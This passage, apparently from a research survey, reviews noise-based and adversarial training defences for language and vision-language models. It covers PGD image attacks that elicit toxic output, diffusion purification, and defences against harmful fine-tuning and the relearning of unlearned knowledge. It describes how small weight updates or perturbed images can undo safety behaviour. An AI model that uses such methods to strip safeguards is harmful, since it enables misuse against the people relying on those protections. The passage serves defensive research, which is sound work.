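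Later papers still use quite different settings for latent adversarial training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an ℓ2 radius of 6.0 and 16 attack steps, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2.0 and eight steps. Activations differ in size between models and layers, so there is no standard radius like the 8/255 used for images.

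### Noise that improves answers

Random noise has a separate use in training chatbots. *NEFTune* (2023) adds it to the embeddings while a model learns to follow instructions, with the aim of improving its answers rather than its security. The noise is uniform, not Gaussian. Each coordinate gets a random number between −1 and 1, multiplied by

α/√(Ld),

where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of coordinates per token and α sets the strength. The whole noise vector then has a length of about α/√3, however long the text is. With α = 5, that is 2.9. The rule comes from research on adversarial training, which limits the total size of a perturbation in the same way.

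*SymNoise* (2023) reports that a related kind of noise, symmetric noise, raised a Llama-2-7B model's score on a test of answer quality from 29.8% with standard training to 69.0%. That was 6.7% higher in relative terms than the score with NEFTune's uniform noise. Gaussian noise also did worse than symmetric noise and tended to produce longer answers. These scores don't measure resistance to attacks, so they aren't evidence that embedding noise makes a chatbot safer.

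### Models that read images

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can again make small changes to pixels. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, found that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 made three such models less helpful and more likely to produce toxic text.

They then trained the part of each model that processes images on a new set of 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones. They added noise to 70% of the images, with σ between 0.01 and 0.15. The table gives the share of prompts that led to a toxic answer. The attacks used PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 32/255.

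| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Noisy, before | Noisy, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% | 29.9% | 57.2% | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 57.7% | 43.6% | 60.1% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% | 16.0% | 44.1% | 16.5% | 53.7% |

Much of the improvement must come from the safety examples, because toxic answers also became much rarer with clean images. The gap between clean and noisy images shows the effect of the noise more clearly. Noise raised MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic answers by 9.3 points before training and by only 0.5 points afterwards. For InternVL2, the gap shrank less, from 6.7 points to 4.6. Helpfulness on clean images fell by 3.7 points for InternVL2 and 2.7 for LLaVA, and barely changed for MiniGPT-4.

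The training offered little protection against attacks. The original MiniGPT-4 gave toxic answers to 59.4% of prompts when shown images attacked at the same radius. The training improved this by about six points, compared with 28 under random noise. Image classifiers show the same pattern.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a diffusion model to partly clean each image first. What remains of the attack looks more like Gaussian noise, which the vision-language model has learned to handle. This lowered the rate for attacked images to 33.4% for InternVL2, 43.9% for LLaVA and 13.6% for MiniGPT-4, close to the rates for clean images. However, the attack images they describe for MiniGPT-4 came from an earlier study that optimised them against the vision-language model alone. An attacker who also accounted for the diffusion model might do better. Their main comparisons include no adversarially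 trained model, so they don't show which kind of training works better.

### Protection from harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a language model's safety training. This attack changes the model's weights, so some defences perturb the weights rather than the input during training.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tested both random and worst-case versions of this idea. They worked on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In one of their examples, a single pass through 20 to 60 of the removed texts was enough to bring the knowledge back. Their worst-case method, sharpness-aware minimization, trains the model to keep the knowledge suppressed under the most harmful small change to its weights. If ℓ is the loss for forgetting, the objective is approximately

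ℓ(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖,

where ρ is the largest change allowed and the gradient is with respect to the weights. This is the adversarial training penalty with weights in place of pixels. The random version averages the loss over Gaussian noise in the weights. Fan and colleagues conclude that sharpness-aware minimization and the other smoothing methods they tried all made relearning harder, and they put most emphasis on the worst-case method.

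Latent adversarial training also slows relearning. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained unlearned models on two examples for up to 20 steps. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models originally trained without latent attacks, and 59.9% in models trained with them.

*Vaccine* (2024) perturbs the activations during safety training in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It also tests random perturbations, but its main results are for the gradient-based kind. The next table shows how often Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some of them harmful.

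| Harmful share of the examples | Ordinary safety training | Gradient-based perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

The perturbations lowered the rate in every row, but they lowered it by about six points even when none of the examples were harmful. When 5% were harmful, the perturbations almost completely prevented a rise from that lower starting level. When 20% were harmful, the rate rose by 14.2 points from its starting level, compared with 11.4 points for ordinary safety training. The method may therefore do more to make the model safer at the start than to protect it from heavily contaminated data. It also doubles the time each training step takes.

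Random noise can also help after harmful fine-tuning. *Panacea* (2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a harmfully fine-tuned model made its answers safer but hurt its performance, so the paper replaces the random noise with a more carefully chosen perturbation. Adding noise after fine-tuning is a repair rather than noise training, but the difficulty is the same, because noise strong enough to disrupt harmful behaviour also disrupts useful behaviour.

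Most work in 2026 has continued to use worst-case perturbations. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines perturbations of the activations with a defence against simulated harmful updates to the weights, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the attacks used in training. Such protection may not last. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports weaknesses in defences for models with public weights, which an attacker can keep fine-tuning for as long as necessary.
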